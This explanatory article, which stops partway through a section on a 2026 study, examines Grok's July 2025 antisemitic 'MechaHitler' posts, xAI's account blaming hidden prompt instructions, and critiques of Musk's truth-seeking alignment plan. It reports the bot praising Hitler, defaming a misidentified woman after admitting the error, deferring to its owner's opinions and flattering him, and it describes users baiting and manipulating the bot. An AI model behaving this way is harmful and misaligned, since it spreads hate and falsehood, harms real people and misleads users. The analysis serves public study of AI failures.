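# Grok's "MechaHitler" posts as evidence about truth-seeking AI and alignment by prompt

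## What did Grok post in July 2025, and what led up to it?

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, and it answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its text replies that afternoon, deleted many of the posts and apologised a few days later. (The company became a SpaceX subsidiary in February 2026 and now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

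In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter (now X) and took it down after users had baited it into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The Grok posts mattered more in arguments about AI safety because of what xAI had been trying to do. Musk had promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and he holds that an AI that seeks the truth above all will be safe for humanity. xAI had also spent months adjusting Grok's answers by rewriting its instructions. Critics cited the posts against both Musk's theory and xAI's method.

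Commentators differed on whether the posts were a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims and keep to the limits that people intend for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that in 2005 he would have called a prediction of such a failure too pessimistic. He was struck that a company had done this by accident. Others joked that the posts were alignment working as intended, given Musk's own views. In *No, Grok, No*, a commentary from the day after the posts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky. He argued that Musk may well have wanted a more right-wing bot but would have prevented this one had he seen it coming.

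### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that can write and converse because it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers can influence its behaviour at three points. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text of every kind, from encyclopedias to forum arguments. In post-training, developers use examples and feedback to shape how it behaves as an assistant. Finally, they write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

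Alignment by prompt means trying to fix a model's values or behaviour by editing its system prompt instead of training it. Pretraining and post-training change the model itself, whereas a developer who writes a new system prompt leaves the model unchanged and only asks it "to show different sides of its personality", as 80,000 Hours' documentary video *MechaHitler* puts it. The method is attractive because it is fast. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that a developer can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour by editing the prompt, without a full update.

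The system prompt is also only part of the model's context, which is everything it reads when it answers, including the user's message and any posts or web pages it retrieves. Strangers write much of the context for the @grok bot, the X account that answers publicly when a user tags it. A week after the posts, xAI gave an example of how such text can affect answers, which Willison (2025) quotes in *15th July 2025*. xAI's new model, Grok 4, has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, and the searches picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. The @grok bot also has a different system prompt from the private Grok chat, so the same question can get different answers in the two places.

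### February and May 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within days users were sharing answers in which it named Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty, and xAI tried to stop this with a line in the system prompt. Then users found another new line, which told Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, gave the explanation that Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. An employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had pushed the change through without asking anyone. xAI had reversed it as soon as users complained, and Musk had no part in it. Babuschkin even counted the affair as a success for openness, since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem.

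On 14 May the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, streaming services and Medicaid. There is no evidence of such a genocide, though Musk has often promoted the idea. The replies went on for several hours, and someone then deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Whoever made it had got around the company's code review. xAI named nobody. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to block prompt changes without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. In the same month Grok also wrote that it was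 "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, as Czopek (2025) records in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

xAI confirmed both times that somebody had edited the prompt and that this had changed Grok's replies, but outsiders cannot check who made either edit, or why. Grok told users in May that a "rogue employee" was to blame, and in July that Musk had loosened its settings. Neither reply is good evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable information about how its developer has configured it.

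### From Musk's complaints to the shutdown

The July changes began in June, after Grok wrote in reply to a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR notes that this was correct, but Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 21 June he asked X users to send in "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

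On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. On 5 July the bot told a user that Hollywood films were full of propaganda and "anti-white stereotypes", and later in the thread it attributed subversive themes in films to Jewish studio executives. xAI then added two instructions to Grok's public system prompt, on Sunday 6 July according to most reports and on Monday according to Hansen. Grok was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. Both dates are after the first of the Hollywood replies, so the new instructions cannot explain all of Grok's odd behaviour that weekend.

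xAI's changes do seem to have shifted Grok's political answers. When the New York Times asked again about political violence, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the rightward tilt appeared at 10:53 a.m. New York time on the Tuesday, and its main example was a reply calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental". Within hours, Grok was posting much more extreme replies.

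By then a second change was already live. According to a later xAI statement, reproduced on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, a code update at about 11 p.m. California time on Monday had added a set of retired instructions to those the bot was using. It was morning in Poland, and Polish users were the first to notice. The bot had answered them in a neutral tone the day before, but now it joined in with obscenities about a politician.

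At around 8 a.m. in California, an account under the name "Cindy Steinberg" began to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It was a troll account with a stolen photograph and a surname that its owner had chosen to sound Jewish. Users tagged Grok, which took the account for a real person, matched the name to a woman in an unrelated screenshot and remarked of the surname, "Every damn time". The phrase is an antisemitic meme, and when users asked what it meant, Grok explained it and defended it with lines such as "truth ain't always comfy". NPR traced what looks like the same video of the woman to a TikTok post from 2021. Several users told Grok that it had the wrong person. CBS News found that Grok admitted the mistake more than once but then kept talking about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. This may be the most damaging detail of the day for a bot that xAI advertised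 as truth-seeking, because the correction was in its context and made no lasting difference.

The replies about Hitler grew out of this thread. Grok named him as the historical figure best able to deal with "anti-white hate", and in another reply described the Holocaust's measures as effective. Elsewhere it cast doubt on the number of people murdered. Separately, other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies about real people, especially the left-wing commentator Will Stancil, who reported seeing hundreds of posts about himself.

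MechaHitler is a robotic Hitler in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D, as NDTV explained in *What Is MechaHitler?* (2025). According to Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)*, most of Grok's posts using the name were replies to a user's joke that Musk had "made MechaHitler". Grok adopted the name enthusiastically and later called this "pure satire". Mowshowitz thought that a user had tricked Grok in a way that would not have worked on any other model, and that it was therefore a stretch, "but only a bit", to describe Grok as "proclaiming itself" MechaHitler.

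xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt that Tuesday and disabled the bot's text replies at 3:13 p.m. in California, a little over 16 hours after the code change. For a while Grok could answer only with images. At about 4 p.m. its account carried a statement from xAI, which said that the company was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The full explanation came in the night of 11 to 12 July, together with an apology for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", which Engadget quoted in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then went back to answering on X.

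Turkey blocked some access to Grok, Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and 20 members of the US Congress wrote to ask how the posts had come about. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on 9 July without giving a reason, and no direct evidence connects her resignation to the posts. xAI launched Grok 4 that evening as planned, and a week later the US military announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI.

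### How far the screenshots can be trusted

Most of what the public knows about 8 July comes from screenshots of posts that no longer exist, taken by people looking for the worst examples. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how X users call on the bot, gathered 452,045 of its posts from less than three months of spring 2025. That was only a sample, so Grok was writing well over 5,000 posts a day. A few dozen screenshots cannot show what share of its replies went wrong in July.

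Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025 and ran an automatic toxicity detector over Grok's replies. It flagged 0.09% of the replies, none as an attack on a person's identity. The period includes 8 July, so that zero cannot accurately reflect what Grok posted that day. The researchers call the 0.09% a lower bound, because X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them. They also sampled at about half their usual rate in July. A detector that scores wording may well miss "every damn time", because the insult depends on the surname before it.

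The bot was also inconsistent. It praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. At about 3 p.m. in California, minutes before the shutdown, it condemned "Nazism and Hitler unequivocally". 80,000 Hours points out that only the offensive answers were worth sharing. Mowshowitz acknowledges that his own examples are cherry-picked and "somewhat engineered", and adds that a screenshot can leave out instructions given to Grok in a message. On other subjects the bot still gave answers unwelcome to the right, such as that Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service had cost lives. According to reports at the time, the private Grok chat was behaving normally, and xAI later said the fault had affected none of its other services.

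The posts were nevertheless real, and xAI confirmed and apologised for them. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Hidden instructions in users' messages could explain single replies, but are unlikely to explain so many in one day. Still, the selection makes it unclear how much of the behaviour came from Grok and how much from its users. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, asked in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that had been "biased and flawed all along".

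## What caused the posts?

On 12 July xAI said that a code update had caused the posts by accidentally giving the bot a set of old instructions. Much of this account rests on the company's word, but outsiders can check parts of it against the timing of the posts and what happened when xAI changed the bot's prompt again a few days later.

### xAI's account

According to the statement in *Groks instructies*, the 7 July update affected code "upstream" of the @grok bot, apparently code that runs before the model and helps assemble the text it reads. The update triggered an "unintended action" that appended the "deprecated", or retired, instructions. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours, which matches the time of the shutdown and suggests the old instructions stayed in place until xAI turned the bot off. Staff had noticed bad replies that morning. According to 80,000 Hours, they had traced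 the replies to the appended text by 10 July at the latest.

The hidden instructions described the bot as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology). They told it to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. They also told it to bring up any news or backstory related to a post, avoid obvious remarks, and give no links or citations.

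To find out which of these instructions did the damage, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see which part causes an effect. It singled out three lines:

- The bot was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat what the post already contained.

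xAI mostly described the effects of these lines together. To be engaging, the bot ignored its "core values" in some cases and gave unethical or controversial opinions. It also reinforced whatever leanings users had brought to a thread, including hate speech. Only the instruction about tone got an effect of its own: it led the bot to put matching the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

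xAI published no figures from these tests. Nobody outside the company knows how many threads it reran, how often the bad replies came back, or whether any of the lines was enough without the other two.

### How an instruction about tone could produce praise of Hitler

The instruction to match the tone of a post is a plausible cause. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* warns that language models left to themselves will readily produce misinformation and harmful text. Post-training normally makes a calm, assistant-like answer the most likely reply to an abusive post. Telling the model to match the post's tone works against that training, because in a thread full of ethnic insults the best match is another insult. The instruction not to repeat the post may have made this worse, because a bot that has to match a user's tone and also add something new will tend to go further than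 the user did.

Each reply then became part of the thread, so Grok's next reply had to follow an antisemitic post it had written itself. Mowshowitz described this effect on 9 July, before anyone outside xAI had seen the hidden text. He said that a model already producing a certain kind of statement will predict what else a source of such statements would produce, and that the result "gets super ugly". 80,000 Hours suggests there may also have been a larger loop. Grok can search X, and by the middle of the day X was full of screenshots of Grok praising Hitler.

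### The public line was a different text

Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had added to the public prompt that weekend. Before xAI's statement came out, Willison's best guess was also that this line had caused the posts. xAI may have suspected the same, since it removed the line on the day of the posts. But its 12 July statement did not list the line among the causes.

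The two texts are easy to confuse because they are similar in spirit. NPR reported that the public line allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were "well substantiated". The hidden instructions had no such condition, and they barred the bot from citing anything. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, published before the worst of the posts, noted that xAI might also have made changes that were not public.

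xAI soon put the public line back, which gives some evidence of how much it mattered. The New York Times traced the sequence in its analysis of September 2025, which The Decoder summarises. On 11 July the bot got a new prompt that told it to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Grok 4's own prompt contained a similar permission around that time, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Yet The Decoder's summary, written in September, lists no second outburst after the line returned.

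So the public line was probably not enough to cause the posts, but it may have contributed to them. On the morning of 8 July both texts were in the bot's context, and xAI has not said whether its ablations covered the public one. By 15 July the company had also deleted the hidden instructions, rebuilt the system around the bot and added monitoring, any of which could have prevented a repeat.

The Times also tested how the published prompts affected Grok's politics by asking it 41 questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's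 preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This supports one part of xAI's account, that a few sentences of instructions can change Grok's answers a great deal. But moving a survey answer to the right is a much smaller change than praising Hitler, and The Decoder mentions no test of the hidden instructions.

### Was Grok "too compliant"?

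Musk had already offered two short explanations. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he said this during the Grok 4 livestream on the evening of 9 July. But Czopek attributes the remark to a post on X, and Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that the livestream never mentioned the episode. Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok". In software, a regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. This explanation fits xAI's fuller account well, whereas "too compliant" describes only the behaviour and leaves most of the blame with users.

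The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated the bot. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a Bluesky post in which he called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". He wrote that Grok had started the antisemitism itself in one of the most widely shared examples, that nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in the thread, and that several users had pushed back without success.

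TechCrunch does not identify the thread, but its description largely fits the "Cindy Steinberg" exchange. The post that set it off was hateful but not antisemitic, and Grok itself brought up the surname. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post can explain why the bot's reply was vicious, but not why it turned on Jews. The antisemitism must have come from the model's training or from other posts the bot had retrieved. CBS News reported complaints on X that Grok seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts, so retrieval is a real possibility.

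Grok's response to correction is also evidence against Musk's explanation that it was "too compliant". A bot that merely pleased whoever had written last would not have returned to Steinberg after admitting its mistake. xAI's explanation fits this behavior better, because a bot that matches the tone of a whole thread can keep that tone despite a few objections. Even so, Johnston's example rules out the simplest explanation, that Grok only echoed users' bigotry.

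### Was the cause independent of the model?

xAI wrote that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean only that nobody altered the model that night. The overnight change in the bot's behaviour fits that, and so do the reports that the private Grok chat stayed normal. If a newly damaged model had been running everywhere, the private chat should have shown some of the same symptoms.

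Readers could also take the statement to mean that the model had nothing to do with what the bot wrote. The private chat cannot show that, because it had a different prompt, did not reply to strangers in public quarrels, and may have run a different version of the model. To show that the model made no difference, xAI would have to give other models, including older versions of Grok, the same hidden instructions and threads and get similar replies. It has published no such comparison. Its ablations changed the instructions and, as far as xAI described them, did not compare models.

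Members of the House of Representatives raised this problem in their letter to Musk. In a passage printed in Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025), they wrote that Grok "readily generates Nazi ideology" once certain filters are gone. They asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the training data and in the model itself.

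xAI replied in August, in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, called the problem "a bug, plain and simple". Lim wrote that the incident had involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning" (further training on chosen examples) and was confined to the layer that connects the bot to X. Tom Suozzi, one of the lawmakers who had led the letter, said that he was encouraged by such a thorough response. But whether xAI had changed the model during the incident is a separate matter from what the model had already learned, and the lawmakers had asked about the latter. Lim's answer is compatible with a model that had absorbed a great deal of antisemitic text long before July and needed only the wrong instructions to reproduce it.

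A second letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025), came from a group of senators and House members. They asked whether xAI had followed a different process for the 4 July update, and whether its tests had shown any signs of antisemitism before release. xAI does not appear to have answered publicly. Its answer would matter because the main rival explanations all concern changes that xAI made before the night of 7 July.

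### Retraining, missing cautions or a new model

Mowshowitz did not believe that the public line alone could have caused the posts. He was "very confident" that adding it to the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar, and for lack of a better explanation he presumed that xAI had fine-tuned the model. He also raised emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to unrelated areas. Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, likewise thought that a prompt edit is usually too weak to change a chatbot's whole personality. He relayed the theory that xAI had trained Grok on the statements Musk had collected from X users in June, but noted that retraining is expensive.

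Both were writing before xAI revealed the hidden instructions, which are much more provocative than the public line. This weakens their argument but doesn't refute it. The timing is evidence against retraining as the whole cause, since the bot changed sharply overnight. Similarly, Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* observed that a slow drift in the training data would not explain so much antisemitism after a single update. The bot also praised Hitler and then condemned him, and that inconsistency looks more like the effect of a prompt. The pseudonymous AI developer Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that a model pushed into a political stance by instructions alone becomes a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".

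Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and posts the results, wrote that xAI had made a much larger edit to the prompt two days before the MechaHitler posts, removing lines about being cautious with X posts and search results. The prompt that xAI published in May had contained such a warning, telling the bot that the results in its response "are NOT your beliefs", according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Without the warning, Grok would be more likely to take a troll's claim as fact, as it did with Steinberg. Mowshowitz thought this would explain some of the behaviour, but not all of it.

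The May prompt already contained, almost word for word, the hidden instruction to be extremely skeptical and not defer to mainstream media. So at least one of the "deprecated" lines had been in public use two months earlier without producing MechaHitler posts, which is consistent with xAI's decision to blame other lines. If those other lines had also been in use at some point without causing harm, the cause would more likely be something that had changed since, most obviously the model. xAI has not said when it used those lines or why it retired them.

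Walls also suspected that the bot was already running Grok 4, days before its official launch, because it identified so closely with Musk. Early in the episode, it answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI confirmed this on 15 July in a statement that Willison quotes, saying that the model, when asked what it thought, would search for what xAI or Musk had said. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for an early release "decent", but Willison and The Decoder attribute the posts to Grok 3, and xAI's statement did not name the model.

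An early release could explain the weekend's replies about Jewish film executives, which came too early for the hidden instructions to have caused them. It could also be what Musk was referring to in his announcement of 4 July. It would not contradict Lim's letter, because the company could have connected a new model on Saturday and still truthfully said that it altered no model on Monday night.

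### What is documented, inferred and unknown

Users recorded the overnight change in Grok's replies as it happened, and the public prompt shows when xAI added and removed the "politically incorrect" line. xAI is the only source for the hidden text, its starting time and the ablations. The company had launched Grok 4 three days before its statement and had good reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the model. It had less reason to invent instructions telling its bot to be "maximally based and truth seeking", so the text is probably genuine.

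The hidden instructions probably set off the worst of the posts, since they fit both the timing and the way Grok escalated within threads. But the instructions don't mention Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitic content probably came from the model's training or from posts it retrieved. xAI's account therefore explains why the posts appeared on 8 July better than it explains their content.

Outsiders do not know which model was running on 8 July, what the 4 July update changed, or whether xAI had trained Grok on the replies to Musk's June request. xAI could answer most of these questions by publishing its ablation results and the bot's version history. Outsiders can test the published instructions on Grok, but they cannot recreate Grok's input from 8 July without the deleted threads and the posts it retrieved.

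## Do the posts count against the plan to make AI safe by making it seek the truth?

The hidden instructions that probably set off the worst posts called Grok "truth seeking", and in one reply as MechaHitler, which 80,000 Hours reads out in its video, Grok wrote "Long live the pursuit of unfiltered truth". But Musk's plan combines several separate claims, and the posts are evidence about only some of them.

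### The plan in Musk's words

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would start "TruthGPT", "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He said such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* contains both statements. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Plans 'TruthGPT' AI Designed To Understand The Universe* highlights his complaint in the same interview that other developers were "training the AI to lie".

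At xAI's launch discussion in July 2023, Musk added curiosity to the plan. He said a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since "you have to ask whose morality". He also feared that a model taught a moral code could flip into its opposite, which is known as the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), an early and detailed criticism.

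Musk was less sure of himself at the launch of Grok 4, the evening after the posts. He asked, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" and then predicted that it would most likely be good (Fortune, 2025).

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI cannot understand the universe if it is "delusional", so an AI with that mission has to seek the truth, and that its curiosity will extend to what becomes of humanity. In his view, the danger is making AI "politically correct", by which he means making it say things it does not believe. His example is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn about it, so it plans to deliver them dead.

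Musk repeated most of this to his biographer Walter Isaacson in an October 2026 podcast, which TMTPost published in Chinese translation as *马斯克最新访谈*. In December, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he suggested another goal for AI, to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. That goal is a moral value, and in 2023 he had wanted to avoid choosing one.

The truth-seeking plan needs four premises:

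1. Developers can make an AI that seeks the truth, and it will go on doing so as it becomes more capable.
2. An AI that seeks the truth will be curious and want to understand the universe.
3. An AI that wants to understand the universe will find humanity worth keeping.
4. Training an AI to be politically correct teaches it to lie, and that makes it dangerous.

Musk does not present any of this as certain. He told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. A single incident cannot refute a claim about probabilities, though it can make the claim less likely.

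### Would a truth-seeking AI keep humanity?

Alexander liked the spirit of the plan and agreed that writing one culture's morality into an AI felt "creepy", but he thought the plan would be a disaster if it worked. He pointed out that plenty of scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the fruit flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn what it wanted to know about us and then lose interest. Or it might decide that keeping real people alive was an inefficient way to study them, scan everyone, and run simulations instead.

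Patel raised a similar objection with Musk, saying that humans want to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to set up protected zones for them. He also argued that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain little, perhaps slightly more identical robots, and would lose all the information about how humans might develop. Patel answered that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot and give them the other star systems, while humans stayed on Earth.

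Musk's argument gives an AI a reason to keep some humans, but not to let them live well. It also doesn't rebut Alexander's point about simulations, which would take few resources. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths, so a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal. Musk is also inconsistent. In TMTPost's translation, he tells Isaacson that a curious AI would want to help humanity along, and a little later that an AI a million times smarter than us would probably not care about us.

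The MechaHitler posts add almost nothing to this dispute. The @grok bot was writing short replies to strangers and had no power over anyone's survival, and its posts did not come from an attempt to understand the universe. Someone who found Alexander's fruit-fly comparison unconvincing in 2023 could reasonably have held the same view after the posts in July 2025.

Alexander also worried that Musk could not reverse a decision to build an AI that is curious above all, which makes the posts more relevant. If Musk instead built an AI that follows orders, he could order it to be curious and then order it to stop when it started dissecting people. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report that Musk more recently told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible to control. If so, developers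 have to get the AI's values right while they still can, and it matters a great deal whether they know how to make an AI seek the truth.

### Were the posts a failure to seek the truth?

Defenders of the plan can reply that Grok was not telling the truth. In the "Cindy Steinberg" thread it repeated a mistake it had already admitted, and it called the figure of six million Holocaust victims "bloated BS". An AI that spreads falsehoods and praises Hitler isn't seeking the truth, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that a truth-seeking AI would be safe.

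Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with the far right, took the opposite view. He thought xAI had removed the filters and Grok had revealed a truth that the filters normally hide. If he were right, the posts would be a horrifying success for truth-seeking.

The record of that day does not support him. xAI said it had added instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, so it had not simply removed filters. Grok's claims were also often wrong where outsiders could check them. Grok defended its remark about the name Steinberg as "pattern recognition", but a troll had made up the example to fit the pattern, choosing the name because it sounded Jewish.

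Grok also praised Hitler and condemned him on the same day, so a reader who treats the praise as the hidden truth needs a reason to discount the condemnation. If a language model produces an antisemitic claim when its instructions change, that shows only that people have written such things. The members of Congress who suspected that the model itself was at fault could be right about what it had learned even if Torba is wrong about the world.

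The posts also fit poorly with Musk's warning about political correctness. He feared that a model trained to be inoffensive would go mad or turn into its opposite. Alexander doubted this in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and it refused when he tried to lead it into praising Hitler. Two years later Grok did praise Hitler, while running on hidden instructions that described it as not afraid to offend the politically correct. One could still argue that Grok's earlier training had been too politically correct and that the new instructions flipped it into its opposite. But the instruction about tone is a simpler explanation, because it requires no such reversal.

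So the defenders are right that the posts were a failure to seek the truth. But that means xAI had not managed the plan's first step, which is to make an AI that seeks the truth.

### Can developers make an AI seek the truth?

Alexander's other objection in 2023 was that nobody could build a maximally curious AI even if they wanted to. Developers reward a model for some actions and penalise others, but many different goals can lead to the same rewarded actions. Suppose xAI rewards an AI for acting curious, and the AI looks for lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to be curious in the way Musk intended, or it may have learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. An AI with the second goal might eventually destroy the solar system, because it can be completely certain about empty space. xAI could not tell which goal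 the AI had learned from its tests during training. Alexander added that the problem was no worse for xAI than for anyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the posts bore this out. They write in their supplement that Musk's plan misfired for the most basic reason: "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." They link the posts to the public prompt line rather than the hidden one, but their argument doesn't depend on which text caused the posts. They also doubt Musk's proposed remedy of training new versions of Grok on data cleared of misleading material. In their view, training an AI to seek truth does not make it robustly care about truth.

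The posts support a narrower conclusion than that. Alexander's argument is about an AI that passes every test and turns out much later to have the wrong goal. Grok's failure was much cruder, and anyone on X could see it within hours. xAI also says it followed an accident with instructions, and one company's accident is weak evidence about what every developer will ever be able to do. But blaming the code does not fully defend the plan. If concern for the truth had been well established in the model, a few lines about tone and engagement should not have been enough to displace it, yet by xAI's description they led the bot to ignore its "core values".

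Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are better evidence, because they came from a product that xAI had launched on purpose. Looking up its owner's opinions is a fairly sensible way for a model with none of its own to guess what it is supposed to think, but a poor way to find out what is true. To fix this, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to rely on what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said. This changed what the model did, but not whatever training had made it look to Musk.

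In November 2025 Grok began to make absurd claims praising Musk, including that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed users for manipulating it, as he had in July. The flattery did far less harm than the posts about Hitler, but it is harder to attribute to far-right trolls or to instructions that xAI had since removed. A truth-seeking AI should be able to answer a leading question about its owner truthfully.

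Patel asked Musk how he would keep Grok truth-seeking as it became smarter. Musk answered that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", reason from true and consistent axioms, and have its work tested against reality. A rocket with a design error will blow up, whatever the AI says about it. Patel objected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, so an AI could be rigorous about physics and still be something nobody should want to give power to. It could also design a working engine and lie about what it had done. Musk conceded that physics would not settle everything but thought it was "a very big deal".

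Testing Grok against physics would not have helped on 8 July, because no physics experiment can check a chatbot's insinuation about a surname. The users' corrections were the nearest thing to a test, but they had no lasting effect. Musk's other proposal is more promising. He wants "debuggers", tools for looking inside a model and tracing an error to the stage of training that caused it, and he told Patel that xAI was working on them. With good enough debuggers, xAI could find out whether a model seeks the truth or only sounds as if it does. That would answer much of Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism about training, but none of their objections to truth-seeking as a goal.

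### Who decides what is true?

The economist Paul Krugman thinks Musk's difficulty is political. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, he describes asking Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Its AI summaries answered yes to the first and, in effect, no to the second. Krugman argues that language models usually summarise informed opinion well, and that today's American right rejects informed opinion on such subjects. He therefore thinks Musk could move Grok to the right only by getting it to accept conspiracy theories, many of which are antisemitic. He concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, there is no way to make an AI friendly to Trump's movement "without also making it vile and insane".

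Two questions to a search engine are not enough to establish Krugman's conclusion, and he says he has no expertise in the technology. The rightward shift that the New York Times measured also counts against his conclusion, because it came without further praise of Hitler.

But Krugman has found a real gap in the plan, which is that somebody has to decide which of a model's answers are untruthful. Musk once described political correctness as "simply another way of saying untruthful things", in a clip that 80,000 Hours uses. At xAI the person deciding was often Musk, as when he promised to fix Grok over its correct answer about political violence. If a developer trains a model to drop a conclusion that the evidence supports, the model learns to say things it has reason to think false. Musk says this must never happen to an AI, and his own argument about HAL would apply here. Any developer,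 whatever their politics, would face the same problem, because training a model for truth means training it on what the developer believes is true.

### Have later versions done better?

The most useful evidence on this comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a September 2026 study by Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University. He tested six AI systems in 7,500 conversations, following a plan registered in advance. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a political outlook through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. In the conversations about Nazism, some of the scripted users were sympathetic to the Nazi period, and a score of 10 meant unambiguous condemnation.

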